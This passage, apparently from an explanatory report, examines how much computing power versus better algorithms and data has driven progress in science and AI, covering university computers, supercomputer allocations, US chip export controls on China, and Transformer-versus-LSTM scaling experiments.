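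This is convincing for subjects like weather forecasting and crystallography, where people had been doing the same calculations by hand. It is less clear how far it applies to other subjects.

One problem is that universities decided when to buy computers. A physics department that was about to hire people for numerical work had more reason to press for one, and the triple difference would count the new hires' papers as an effect of the computer. The number of authors in the exposed subfields rose relative to the others, so some of the extra papers came from extra people. If the computer attracted them, the university benefited, but their papers don't show how much more each scientist achieved. Including those papers may also overstate the benefit to science as a whole, since some of these people may have left other universities to use the computer.

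Citations are also an imperfect measure. Everyone who uses a numerical method can cite the paper that introduced it, whether or not the method led to any discovery. Other researchers tended to cite the computer papers as sources of methods and concepts and were less likely to cite them as evidence for a finding. Patents were no more likely to cite the computer papers than to cite other papers.

The size of the speedup also makes it hard to apply the result to AI. The ENIAC, completed in 1946, was about 1,000 times as fast as the mechanical devices before it, and scientists had decades of unsolved calculations to run on it. AI developers have for years used as much compute as they could get. If they have already tried most of the ideas that their machines allow, the next doubling of compute may make fewer new ideas possible than the ENIAC did.

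### More compute for people who already had some

Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied scientists who already had computers but wanted more. XSEDE, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), gave researchers time on a network of supercomputers. A committee of about 60 scientists judged how much time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Demand always exceeded supply, so the administrators used a formula to reduce the recommended amounts.

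The size of the cut depended on how busy the machines were that quarter, how much the committee had recommended, and how much of the project's money came from the NSF. Boudou and McKeon adjusted for the last two. The remaining differences in cuts should have little to do with project quality, because no applicant controlled how much everyone else asked for.

The sample covers 711 projects between 2015 and 2022. The average project received 90% of its recommended allocation, but one in ten received 59% or less. An increase of 10 percentage points in that share led to about 15% more papers.

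That is a large effect, because going from 90% to 100% of the recommendation means only 11% more compute, and the number of papers rose by a larger percentage. One possible reason is that a long simulation may yield nothing publishable if it runs out of time before the end. Another is that the study counted only papers that acknowledged XSEDE or that researchers had reported to the programme, so a scientist who finished the work on another machine might seem to have published less. Boudou and McKeon think few scientists could do that, and researchers they interviewed said their universities' machines were too small.

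With the extra compute, researchers also took on broader projects and less popular topics. Average citations didn't change significantly, whereas the first university computers had raised them. This would make sense if the first machines let scientists solve important, long-standing problems, and later additions mostly let them do more work of similar value. But the two studies differ in too many ways to test that explanation.

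Materials research and biophysics were the most common fields in the sample, and scientists in these fields mostly use supercomputers to simulate physical systems. Compute may matter less, or differently, to people who study computing itself. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reports that chemistry departments with access to one of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers were twice as efficient at producing research as those without. Civil engineering departments with access were 35% more efficient, but computer science departments were no more efficient. This is weaker evidence than the XSEDE study because universities with supercomputers differ from others in many ways. It also comes from a time when few computer scientists trained very large neural networks. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a result from chemistry applies to AI research.

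### Chip controls since 2022

Export controls have now created unequal access to chips in AI itself. To slow Chinese progress in AI, the US introduced its first broad controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). It expanded them on 17 October 2023 and revised them again on 2 December 2024. The later versions closed loopholes and further restricted the tools for making chips (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025).

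In early 2025, the US announced a framework that would have required licences for exports to more countries, partly to reduce smuggling. In May, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the framework before companies had to comply, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The blog Smart AI Trends (2026) reports that on 15 January 2026 the department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for China and began to judge applications case by case. The new limits on processing power and memory speed allow Nvidia's H200 chip but not its more powerful successors.

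Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips was 23.6-fold before this policy change and 3.54-fold after it. The estimate compares single chips, and a company can make up some of the gap by using more chips. Chinese companies may also not take full advantage of the new rules. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Beijing has encouraged them to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", and cites a forecast that domestic chips will take half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

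The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of good software making up for restricted hardware. It trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the first export controls. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3's final training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips.

That figure leaves out the company's earlier research and experiments, as the technical report notes, and final training runs used only a small part of the compute budget at the developers Denain and Wu examined. The low total for V3 therefore shows that a skilled team could train a strong model cheaply once it knew how, but it doesn't show how much compute the team used to learn this. Having to use the H800 was also only a mild restriction. It did the main AI calculations about as fast as the H100, the version sold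 elsewhere, but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, so DeepSeek's engineers had to work around slow connections more than a shortage of computing power.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of the lag cover open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Several of the best are Chinese, so people often use open models to judge Chinese progress. This measure is inexact, because Chinese companies may keep their best models closed and other countries publish open models too.

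Using its index of many tests, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag has widened slightly since October 2025.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite trend on cybersecurity tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a newer estimate, from October 2026, that the later GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks.

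These numbers depend heavily on the choice of tests. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The newsletter Interconnects objects that standard evaluations can also mislead because they run models in simple setups, without the coding tools that developers trained them to use.

### Did software make up for the chips?

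Some writers take a lag of only a few months as a sign that better software has made up for the missing chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues this from DeepSeek's use of the H800. It also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But a company that has to reinvent a part it used to buy will also spend more and may patent more. And because these were chip companies, their patents don't show how fast anyone improved AI models.

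Chinese AI companies seem to have worked harder on efficiency. Kyle Chan, in written testimony for a US House committee, said that Chinese laboratories were trying to get more out of limited compute. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* quotes Tencent's president telling investors that the firm had "ample high-end chips" for several more training cycles, thanks partly to better software. But executives have reason to reassure investors, and his remark also suggests that Tencent still had plenty of good chips.

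The other reading is that chips still determine how far China lags. Chinese developers have skilled researchers and can read the same papers as everyone else, yet they remain behind. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) credits the controls with giving the US a commanding lead in some respects, but expresses doubt that the effect will last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI. Both can be right, because the controls could slow China's progress without stopping it.

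The lag alone can't settle the matter, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose frontier software becomes 10 times as efficient each year, as Ho guesses, and training compute doubles every six months, as Sevilla and colleagues found for the years after 2010. Effective compute then grows 40-fold a year, so the leader has about 3.4 times as much as a developer four months behind.

If that developer also has 3.4 times less training compute, its software is as good as the leader's and chips explain the whole lag. If it has 10 times less, equally good software would leave it about seven and a half months behind, so a lag of only four months would mean that its software was about three times as efficient as the leader's. We therefore need to know how much compute the developer used to tell whether its software is better or only as good. The result also depends on how fast software improves. Over Ho's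 whole range, from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, a four-month lag corresponds to 2 to 6 times less effective compute.

Even a reliable figure for the compute gap wouldn't show how much of it came from the controls. Chan gives three reasons why Chinese companies have less compute than American ones: US policy, the weakness and scarcity of Chinese chips, and a much smaller supply of capital. Some of the lag would probably exist even without the controls.

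### Leaks between the two groups

A university without a computer in 1955 really did have to manage without one. Chinese AI developers have had several ways round the controls.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Chinese firms stockpiled chips before the export rules took effect and also found ways to use cloud computing. Stockpiles delay the shock by an unknown amount of time, so a study that dates the shock to October 2022 may look for an effect too early. Companies were also less surprised by the later rules, because they had already seen the first ones.

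Smuggling and renting make the size of the shock uncertain as well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls themselves provide no way to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments through third countries, or stop a company from renting similar compute abroad. Owners of smuggled chips are unlikely to report them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive about their machines, but found that this had little effect on its own data.

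Because of these leaks, Chinese developers lost less compute than the rules imply. If researchers assume the legal restrictions were fully effective and see only a short lag, they will underestimate how much compute matters.

Knowledge also passes between the groups. A Chinese laboratory can read an American paper and use a method that took large experiments to discover, without running those experiments itself. It can also train a model on the answers of a stronger American model, a practice called distillation, and so benefit from some of the compute that went into the American one. Both practices reduce the lag, so a short lag doesn't show that Chinese researchers could have made the same progress alone.

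American companies can copy Chinese methods too. If DeepSeek finds a way to halve the compute needed for training and publishes it, its rivals can soon use it on more chips. The lag could then stay at four months even if Chinese researchers were improving software faster than anyone else. Comparing the two groups' results therefore can't show which of them made the discoveries. Researchers would have to trace where each important method came from and how much compute its inventors had.

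### Looking for a causal effect

Jin and colleagues tried to measure how Chinese developers responded to the controls. They looked at activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, in the five weeks before and after each of the three US chip rules and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. They counted how often people copied language-model projects, then compared the change with the change for other projects, and compared China with the US.

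Around the four events, Chinese developers' weekly copies of the average language-model project rose by 0.143, or about one extra copy every seven weeks. American developers' copies rose by 0.012, or about one extra copy every 83 weeks. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards open models that Chinese developers could run and adapt themselves.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this. The study used the time of day to estimate where developers were, and assigned everything up to hour 17 to China. If the times are in universal time, as GitHub's records normally are, the "Chinese" group includes the European working day and the morning on the American east coast. The CHIPS Act mainly supported chip-making and research in the US, so it did little to reduce anyone's compute. DeepSeek's release of V3 in late December 2024, less than five weeks after the last event, could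 have produced a burst of interest in language models independently of export controls.

They also found that after the 2022 controls, China published more papers on efficient use of compute relative to the US. This could be a response to a shortage of chips. But the measure compares the number of papers, not their share of each country's AI research. Chinese AI research was growing quickly, so the difference could have widened even if Chinese researchers cared no more about efficiency than before.

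Neither result measures whether Chinese researchers found better software faster or more slowly than they would have with more chips. A study could measure this with the design that Aldighieri and Malpassi used for universities. It would rank areas of AI by how much compute their typical experiments needed before October 2022, and compare progress in the areas that needed more compute with progress in those that needed less, in China and elsewhere. A shortage of capital or a general boom in Chinese AI would cancel out if it affected all areas equally. Copying between countries would still make the estimated effect too small.

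## Training experiments that vary algorithm and scale separately

Chinese and American laboratories differ in chips, staff, capital and data. A researcher who trains the models can change either the algorithm or the amount of compute while holding everything else fixed. The design resembles the crossed experiments on chess engines and logic solvers, except that the researcher trains both the old and the new network from scratch at every scale.

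### Reading the saving off two curves

The researcher trains models with the old method at several levels of compute and plots a curve of error against compute, then does the same for the new method. At any given error, the distance between the curves shows how much compute the new method saves.

For language models, the usual measure of error is the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. A loss of 5.3 means that this probability was typically about 0.5%, and a loss of 4.4 means about 1.2%. No model can reach zero, because text is never fully predictable. As compute grows, the loss usually follows a power law:

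loss = *E* + *B* / compute^*α*

*E* is the part that no model can remove, *B* is a constant, and *α* determines how quickly the removable part shrinks. On logarithmic scales, the removable part falls along a straight line with steepness *α*.

Two methods with the same *α* have parallel lines, and the new one reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If the new method has a larger *α*, the lines diverge and the saving grows with compute, so the improvement is scale-dependent.

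### Small gains from most changes

Hans Gundlach and colleagues used this design in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out which inventions had made language models more efficient. They tested the smaller inventions first, on a tiny modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights. The Transformer is the type of network behind nearly all of today's large language models. They swapped one component at a time for an older version and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

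| What changed | Old version | New version | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a unit turns its total into an output | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
| How the network keeps track of word order | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44 times |
| Where each layer rescales its numbers | after the main step | before it | 1.87 times |
| How it rescales them | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 times |
| How training adjusts the weights | SGD | AdamW | 1.87 times |
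| How the size of the adjustments changes during training | older schedules | cosine decay | under 1.05 times |

These savings were generally smaller than the inventors of each method had claimed. They also didn't multiply when Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes together. The product of the separate results was a 3.43-fold loss of efficiency, but the fitted curves showed only a 1.33-fold loss. An old component may do badly in a new network because the other parts no longer suit it. The researchers compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain, though, because individual training runs showed a 2.7-fold combined loss.

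All the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer, together produced less than a tenfold gain at this scale. They estimated from other people's work that the inventions they had not tested added less than another tenfold gain. The combined gain is therefore less than 100-fold, far short of the 22,000-fold software gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from published models.

### The Transformer's growing lead

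The missing gains might appear only at larger scales, so Gundlach and colleagues next compared whole scaling curves for an older design and the Transformer. The older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading network for text before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a memory after each, while a Transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly.

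Researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers on web text at eight sizes, up to 29 million weights for the Transformer. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, training compute ranged from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, but stayed below 10^17 for the LSTMs. To reach the same loss as a Transformer, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16.

A 2026 revision of the paper gives the steepness of each line, 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute *T*, an LSTM needs compute that grows as *T*^(0.093/0.067), or *T*^1.39. The Transformer's saving, which is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, grows as *T*^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute. Starting from 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP, this rule predicts a saving of 24 at 3 × 10^16, close to the measured 26.

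The smaller inventions had less effect on steepness. A Transformer with the four older components had a steepness of 0.089, so its line ran almost parallel to the modern Transformer's. Changing the rule for adjusting the weights also made little difference to the steepness.

Earlier studies had mostly found that new designs shift the line without making it steeper. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found no difference in slope between the LSTM and another recurrent network, and a 2022 study that found little difference between Transformers and Transformer-LSTM hybrids. But a 2021 study of speech models also found a steeper line for Transformers than for LSTMs.

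### Dividing a budget between model and text

The other scale-dependent change was a better rule for using a given amount of training compute. A Transformer's training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of words or word pieces in the training text, so a developer with more compute can enlarge the model or train it on more text.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Researchers later traced Kaplan's mistake to experiments on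 small models, an incomplete count of the models' weights and an unsuitable training schedule.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this correction instead of training models to measure it. They took Hoffmann's formula,

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28,

and worked out how much compute each rule needs to reach the same loss. Kaplan's rule costs little at first. Their result implies that switching to Hoffmann's saves a factor of only 1.1 at 10^18 FLOP and 1.2 at 10^20, but 3.4 at 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23. With large budgets, the shortage of text becomes the main problem. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the last term of the formula by only 16% under Kaplan's rule, compared with almost 30% under Hoffmann's.

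### Extending the lines to the largest models

By 2025, the largest training runs in the trend that Gundlach and colleagues used had reached about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. At that scale, their lines give a total saving of 21,400 times relative to the LSTM. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule accounts for a factor of 846, and the better budget rule for a factor of nearly 10. Together they make up 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest is a factor of 2 for "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each word. That factor comes from other studies.

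For 2012 to 2023, the total gain was 6,930 times, or 2.23 times a year. That is about a third of Ho and colleagues' 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces or many small inventions could explain the difference. The revision lowers the total to 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year, but raises the saving at the small end from 6.3 to 7.9 times.

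Everything above 10^18 FLOP is extrapolation. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho calls it "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", and the LSTM's line has to be extended even further. According to these extrapolated lines, an LSTM would need close to 10^27 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 10^23 FLOP. That is ten orders of magnitude more compute than the study used to train its largest LSTM.

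Small errors in the slopes can therefore change the estimated total saving greatly. The revision tests differences in steepness 25% smaller and larger than the estimate. If the lines must pass through the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, the total saving by 2023 ranges from 485 to 35,860 times. Without that requirement, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million times. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is more robust than the estimated total.

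Poorly tuned LSTMs may be a larger source of error than the statistical fit. Few people have tried to train large LSTMs well, whereas researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Turning off dropout cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, and other settings might help more at larger sizes. If so, part of the Transformer's advantage comes from researchers' greater experience in training it. Small models can also give the wrong slope, which was part of the problem with Kaplan's rule.

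The tests may also have made the LSTM look better than it was in practice. Its training text was plentiful and its budget followed the modern rule, while developers of real LSTMs usually had much less data. Each network also saw only 128 word pieces at a time, roughly a hundred words, so the ability to use a long document well had little effect on the results. There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew over the tested range, but the size of that advantage at 10^23 FLOP is much less certain.

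### Measured progress without discoveries

If the lines keep diverging, software can seem to improve even when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a company uses the same modern Transformer for years and only increases the training compute. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises every year because the gap between the two lines widens, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer of the same date stays the same. For a series of increasingly large Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues put the growth rate at about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM and at zero when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

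The alternative formula from Cunningham and colleagues, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, is an extreme case of this. Analysts can't observe the efficiency of algorithms, *A*, directly, so they usually infer it by dividing capability, *C*, by training compute, *T*. If *A* stays at 100 while *T* grows from 1 to 10, *C* grows from 1 to 100 and *C*/*T* grows from 1 to 10. An analyst would then report a tenfold gain in software even though *A* had not changed.

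Under this formula, measured efficiency grows in proportion to compute as long as *A* is larger than *T*. Under the conventional formula, *C* = *A* × *T*, it doesn't depend on compute. The lines for the Transformer and the LSTM fall between these two cases, since the saving grows as compute to the power 0.39.

This affects how much of the progress we attribute to compute. By Ho and colleagues' rounded figures, compute accounts for 58% of about 34 doublings. But if the new software had given at most a 100-fold gain without the extra compute, it would have produced fewer than 7 of those doublings. Compute's share would then be at least 81% if we upgrade the software first. This is only an illustration, because it mixes estimates from two quite different studies, but the order of upgrades clearly matters here, as it did for the logic solvers.

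Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) concludes that limits on research into algorithms would probably do little if compute kept growing, because developers could keep getting larger gains from methods they already have. The note finds moderate evidence for this conclusion, but only weak evidence that past rates of software progress are a poor guide to the future.

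### If compute had stopped growing

Cunningham and colleagues think the experiments conclusively rule out the conventional formula. But the diverging lines also fit their other explanation, that researchers found large-scale methods because compute was growing. They suggest that people with small machines have no reason to look for designs that would work brilliantly on far larger computers than anyone owns, and no way to test them, so such designs remain unknown.

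Training experiments can't easily rule this explanation out. They compare methods that people found, and the curves look the same whether large-scale methods were the only good ones available or just the ones worth looking for. Progress towards a fixed target is more informative, because a bigger budget doesn't move the target. Cunningham and colleagues say that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year, at a scale that developers now consider small.

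This seems to conflict with the modest gains in Gundlach and colleagues' small runs, but the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, about fifty times as many as their largest Transformer. Part of the fall in training time may also come from using the chips better, as at DreamWorks. And people who train small models can borrow ideas found with large ones. The 700-fold gain fits the idea that research adapts to whatever scale people care about, but it doesn't show that the same progress would have happened if compute had been scarce.

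The curves suggest that a researcher with modest equipment could discover such methods, although their full value appears only on much larger computers. Even at 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer was six times as efficient as the LSTM, so a small laboratory could have seen that it was better. The final experiments for the revised paper took three days on eight GPUs.

Hoffmann's budget rule was harder to find with small models. Its advantage was only about 10% at 10^18 FLOP, and Kaplan's group had drawn the wrong conclusion from small models. Ho gives two more examples from the later stages of training. Teaching a model from human ratings of its answers, or training it to reason at length, would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but both became very important for larger models. People could have had these ideas earlier, but they needed a large model to find out that the ideas worked.

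### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their curves leave out gains from better data, which could be large. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho guesses that software becomes 10 times as efficient each year. At that rate, it would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two networks don't look different enough to explain such a gain. Models had also improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which a method whose advantage grows with scale can't explain.

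Ho thinks the best case for data is *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, by AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025). Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages. They now filter the text heavily, adjust the mixture and add synthetic text, written by other models, that covers the tasks they care about. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. This spending shows that developers value data, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves them.

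Millidge accepts that algorithms have recently begun to matter more. He mentions new ways for models to learn by trial and error, changes to network design by DeepSeek and Google, and Muon, a newer rule for adjusting weights. But he thinks trial-and-error learning works now partly because better data had already made models good enough to succeed on some of their first attempts.

Part of the apparent gain from better data comes from compute used on other models. Ho uses the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, a 33-fold efficiency gain if BERT's own training is left out. But DistilBERT couldn't have been trained without BERT, and together the two used 103% of the compute that went into BERT alone. Distillation lets many people have a capable small model with little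 additional compute, but it doesn't by itself let a developer go beyond the best existing model.

Datasets are hard to compare by loss because the loss depends on the text used to measure it. A model trained on news will predict news well and computer code badly. Researchers can instead compare scores on questions or tasks. In one large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, with runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, a carefully filtered dataset gave a tenfold efficiency gain, its creators claimed. Most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another.

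A 2026 experiment was designed to separate the effects of data and model design from 2019 to 2025, at a relatively small scale. According to OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, a new open training recipe appeared in each of those years, combining that year's public advances in network design and training methods. The experiment pairs these recipes, which run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with public datasets. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion word pieces from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model.

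The title of the full article, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, is its main result. But the article also calls it naive to conclude that data engineering produced most of the progress of those years and that work on models mattered much less.

That caution is warranted because GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the comparison starts after the largest change in Gundlach and colleagues' study. Small runs also understate improvements that grow with scale, including Hoffmann's budget rule and some of the gains from data. At a common ratio of 20 word pieces per weight, a model with 450 million weights needs only 9 billion word pieces, so small models would gain little from the size of the newer datasets. A full answer would require testing the same pairs of recipe and dataset at several levels of compute.

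### Experiments still on the wish list

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues proposed a trial that would give AI researchers random amounts of compute, but nobody seems to have run it yet. They also suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents as the researchers. An agent can start the same project many times with different compute budgets, whereas a human team would remember its earlier attempts. The result would apply to people only if agents and people depend on experiments to a similar degree.

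As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a 2026 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR varied how much it spent on an agent trying to speed up the training. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People who had worked on the contest estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly than the agent's.

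The agent's budget covered both its own reasoning and its test runs, so the study can't show which of the two ran short. The spending curve also comes from a single run. A trial that fixed the amount of reasoning and varied only the compute for test runs would come closer to measuring how heavily research depends on experiments.

In his Epoch AI essay, Ho asks for larger versions of the scaling experiments and for tests that include post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The benefits of post-training methods can also depend on scale, and he cites a 2025 study in which better algorithms for trial-and-error learning changed the slope of the training curves. Gundlach and colleagues mention an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much as they would have with ten times the compute in the main stage of training, though they also cost far more to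 run.

After talking to Gundlach, Ho got the impression that the original project was short of compute. But larger tests of the LSTM would not require a giant cluster. A run of 10^21 FLOP would be at least 10,000 times as large as any LSTM run in the study, and a chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish it in about a month. An LSTM would take longer, because reading words in sequence leaves much of a GPU idle. A well-funded laboratory could still measure the LSTM's performance across several powers of ten of compute that are now covered only by extrapolation.

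## Splitting past progress by statistics on published models

Developers have already trained hundreds of language models with very different amounts of compute, and some of these models are far larger than any a researcher could afford to train as a test. Several groups have used records of these models to estimate how fast software improves. They need each model's training compute, its release date and some measure of its performance. Developers often keep training compute secret, and many performance tests become too easy within a year or two.

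### Following the compute needed for a fixed score

One method is to track, year by year, the least compute any model has needed to reach a chosen score. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* did this for image recognition. According to Ho and colleagues, the study rebuilt popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold since 2012.

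Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried the method on language models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined many tests into a single capability score, on which GPT-4 gets 1.6 and GPT-5 about 2.65. They then grouped models that scored within 0.3 points of one another and tracked how the least compute used in each group changed over time. The compute needed fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. It fell 3-fold a year for scores between 0.9 and 1.2, and 400-fold for scores between 1.2 and 1.5.

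The width of the groups causes some of this noise. By the paper's own estimate of compute's effect, moving from the bottom of a group to the top with unchanged software takes about six times as much compute. A later model can therefore look up to about six times as efficient as an earlier one in the same group just because it is slightly worse.

Short gaps between releases make these estimates even less reliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, software would become about 244 million (5^12) times as efficient in a year. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho dismisses such figures as outliers and uses the median instead.

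He also compares GPT-3 with the open model gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same amount of training compute but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this he estimates that software became 2 to 5 times as efficient each year.

### Two explanations for the same trend

The other method uses all the models at once and fits an equation such as

performance = *a* × log(compute) + *b* × time,

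where log is the natural logarithm. The number *a* is the value of extra compute, and *b* is how much performance improves each year at a fixed level of compute. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(*b*/*a*), so this is the yearly software gain.

Suppose that log compute grows by 1.4 a year, so compute grows about fourfold, and that performance rises by 1.0 a year. Any values of *a* and *b* for which 1.4*a* + *b* = 1.0 then fit the trend perfectly. Here are two such pairs.

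| *a* | *b* | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from software | Software efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.8 times |
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.03 times |

Over ten years, software becomes about 400 times as efficient in the first case and 1.3 times in the second. Collecting more models doesn't help if they all lie on the same trend.

A slowdown in the growth of compute would help distinguish the two cases. Suppose log compute starts to grow by only 0.7 a year. Performance should then rise by 0.65 a year in the first case (0.35 from compute and 0.30 from software) and by 0.51 in the second. If we observe 0.65, performance growth has fallen by 0.35 while the growth of log compute has fallen by 0.7, so *a* must be 0.35/0.7 = 0.5 and *b* must be 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3.

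This works only if software keeps improving at the same pace. Suppose that the first case is true but researchers need compute to find better methods, so the software gain also halves, from 0.30 to 0.15. Performance now rises by 0.50 a year. The same subtraction gives *a* = 0.71 and *b* = 0, as if software had never improved. These estimates would still correctly forecast another slowdown of this kind, because 0.71 includes the indirect effect of compute on research. But they would be badly wrong about how much compute and software each contributed to past progress.

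Most of the information comes from models with unusually large or small compute for their year. If two models from the same month differ tenfold in compute, their performance should differ by 1.15 when *a* is 0.5 and by 1.61 when it is 0.7. Researchers can't easily produce more of these models themselves. According to a LessWrong discussion of an earlier study of image recognition, *revisiting algorithmic progress*, methods designed for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down, and few people try to develop good methods for small budgets. Small recent models may therefore be worse than they need to be, which makes compute look more valuable than it is.

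### How much does computing power "explain"?

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records from five fields and concluded that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in those fields.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation "explained" |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
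| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | success rate up by 43 percentage points | 85% |

For forecasts up to seven days ahead, the share falls as low as 73%.

"Explains" here refers to R², a measure of how closely the points on a plot follow a line. Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line to performance plotted against log compute, and R² would be 100% if every point lay on that line. In the example above, R² would be 100% in both cases, although software produced 30% of the gain in one and 2% in the other. For most of the fields, the equation has no term for the date, so gains from software that improved in step with compute count as gains from compute.

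They acknowledge this and say their figures implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use bigger machines. Thompson says in MIT News' *Q&A* that forecasters constantly redesign their algorithms to use faster computers, rather than just running an old program on them. Chess gives an idea of how much this could matter. Ten times the compute adds about 120 Elo points to the old engine Rebel and about 210 to Stockfish 3, at the rates hippke measured. Both gains are smaller than the 242 points found across different programs, and some of the difference probably comes from better programs.

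Another analysis in the paper shows how little a high R² can mean. The Rosetta@home project ran its protein-folding program with increasing amounts of compute and changed nothing else. Compute explained 77% to 97% of the variation, which, as Thompson and colleagues say, is unsurprising when nothing else varies. But their regression table implies that ten times the compute raised the score by less than one point out of 100. (The text of the paper gives gains of 3% to 8%, which seem to be ten times too large.)

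The data for some fields are also thin. About 200 papers yielded usable compute figures for only five protein-folding systems. For oil, the researchers had to drop three of the four companies. They also removed the trend over time, because drilling gets harder as the easy sites run out, and the 85% refers to what was left.

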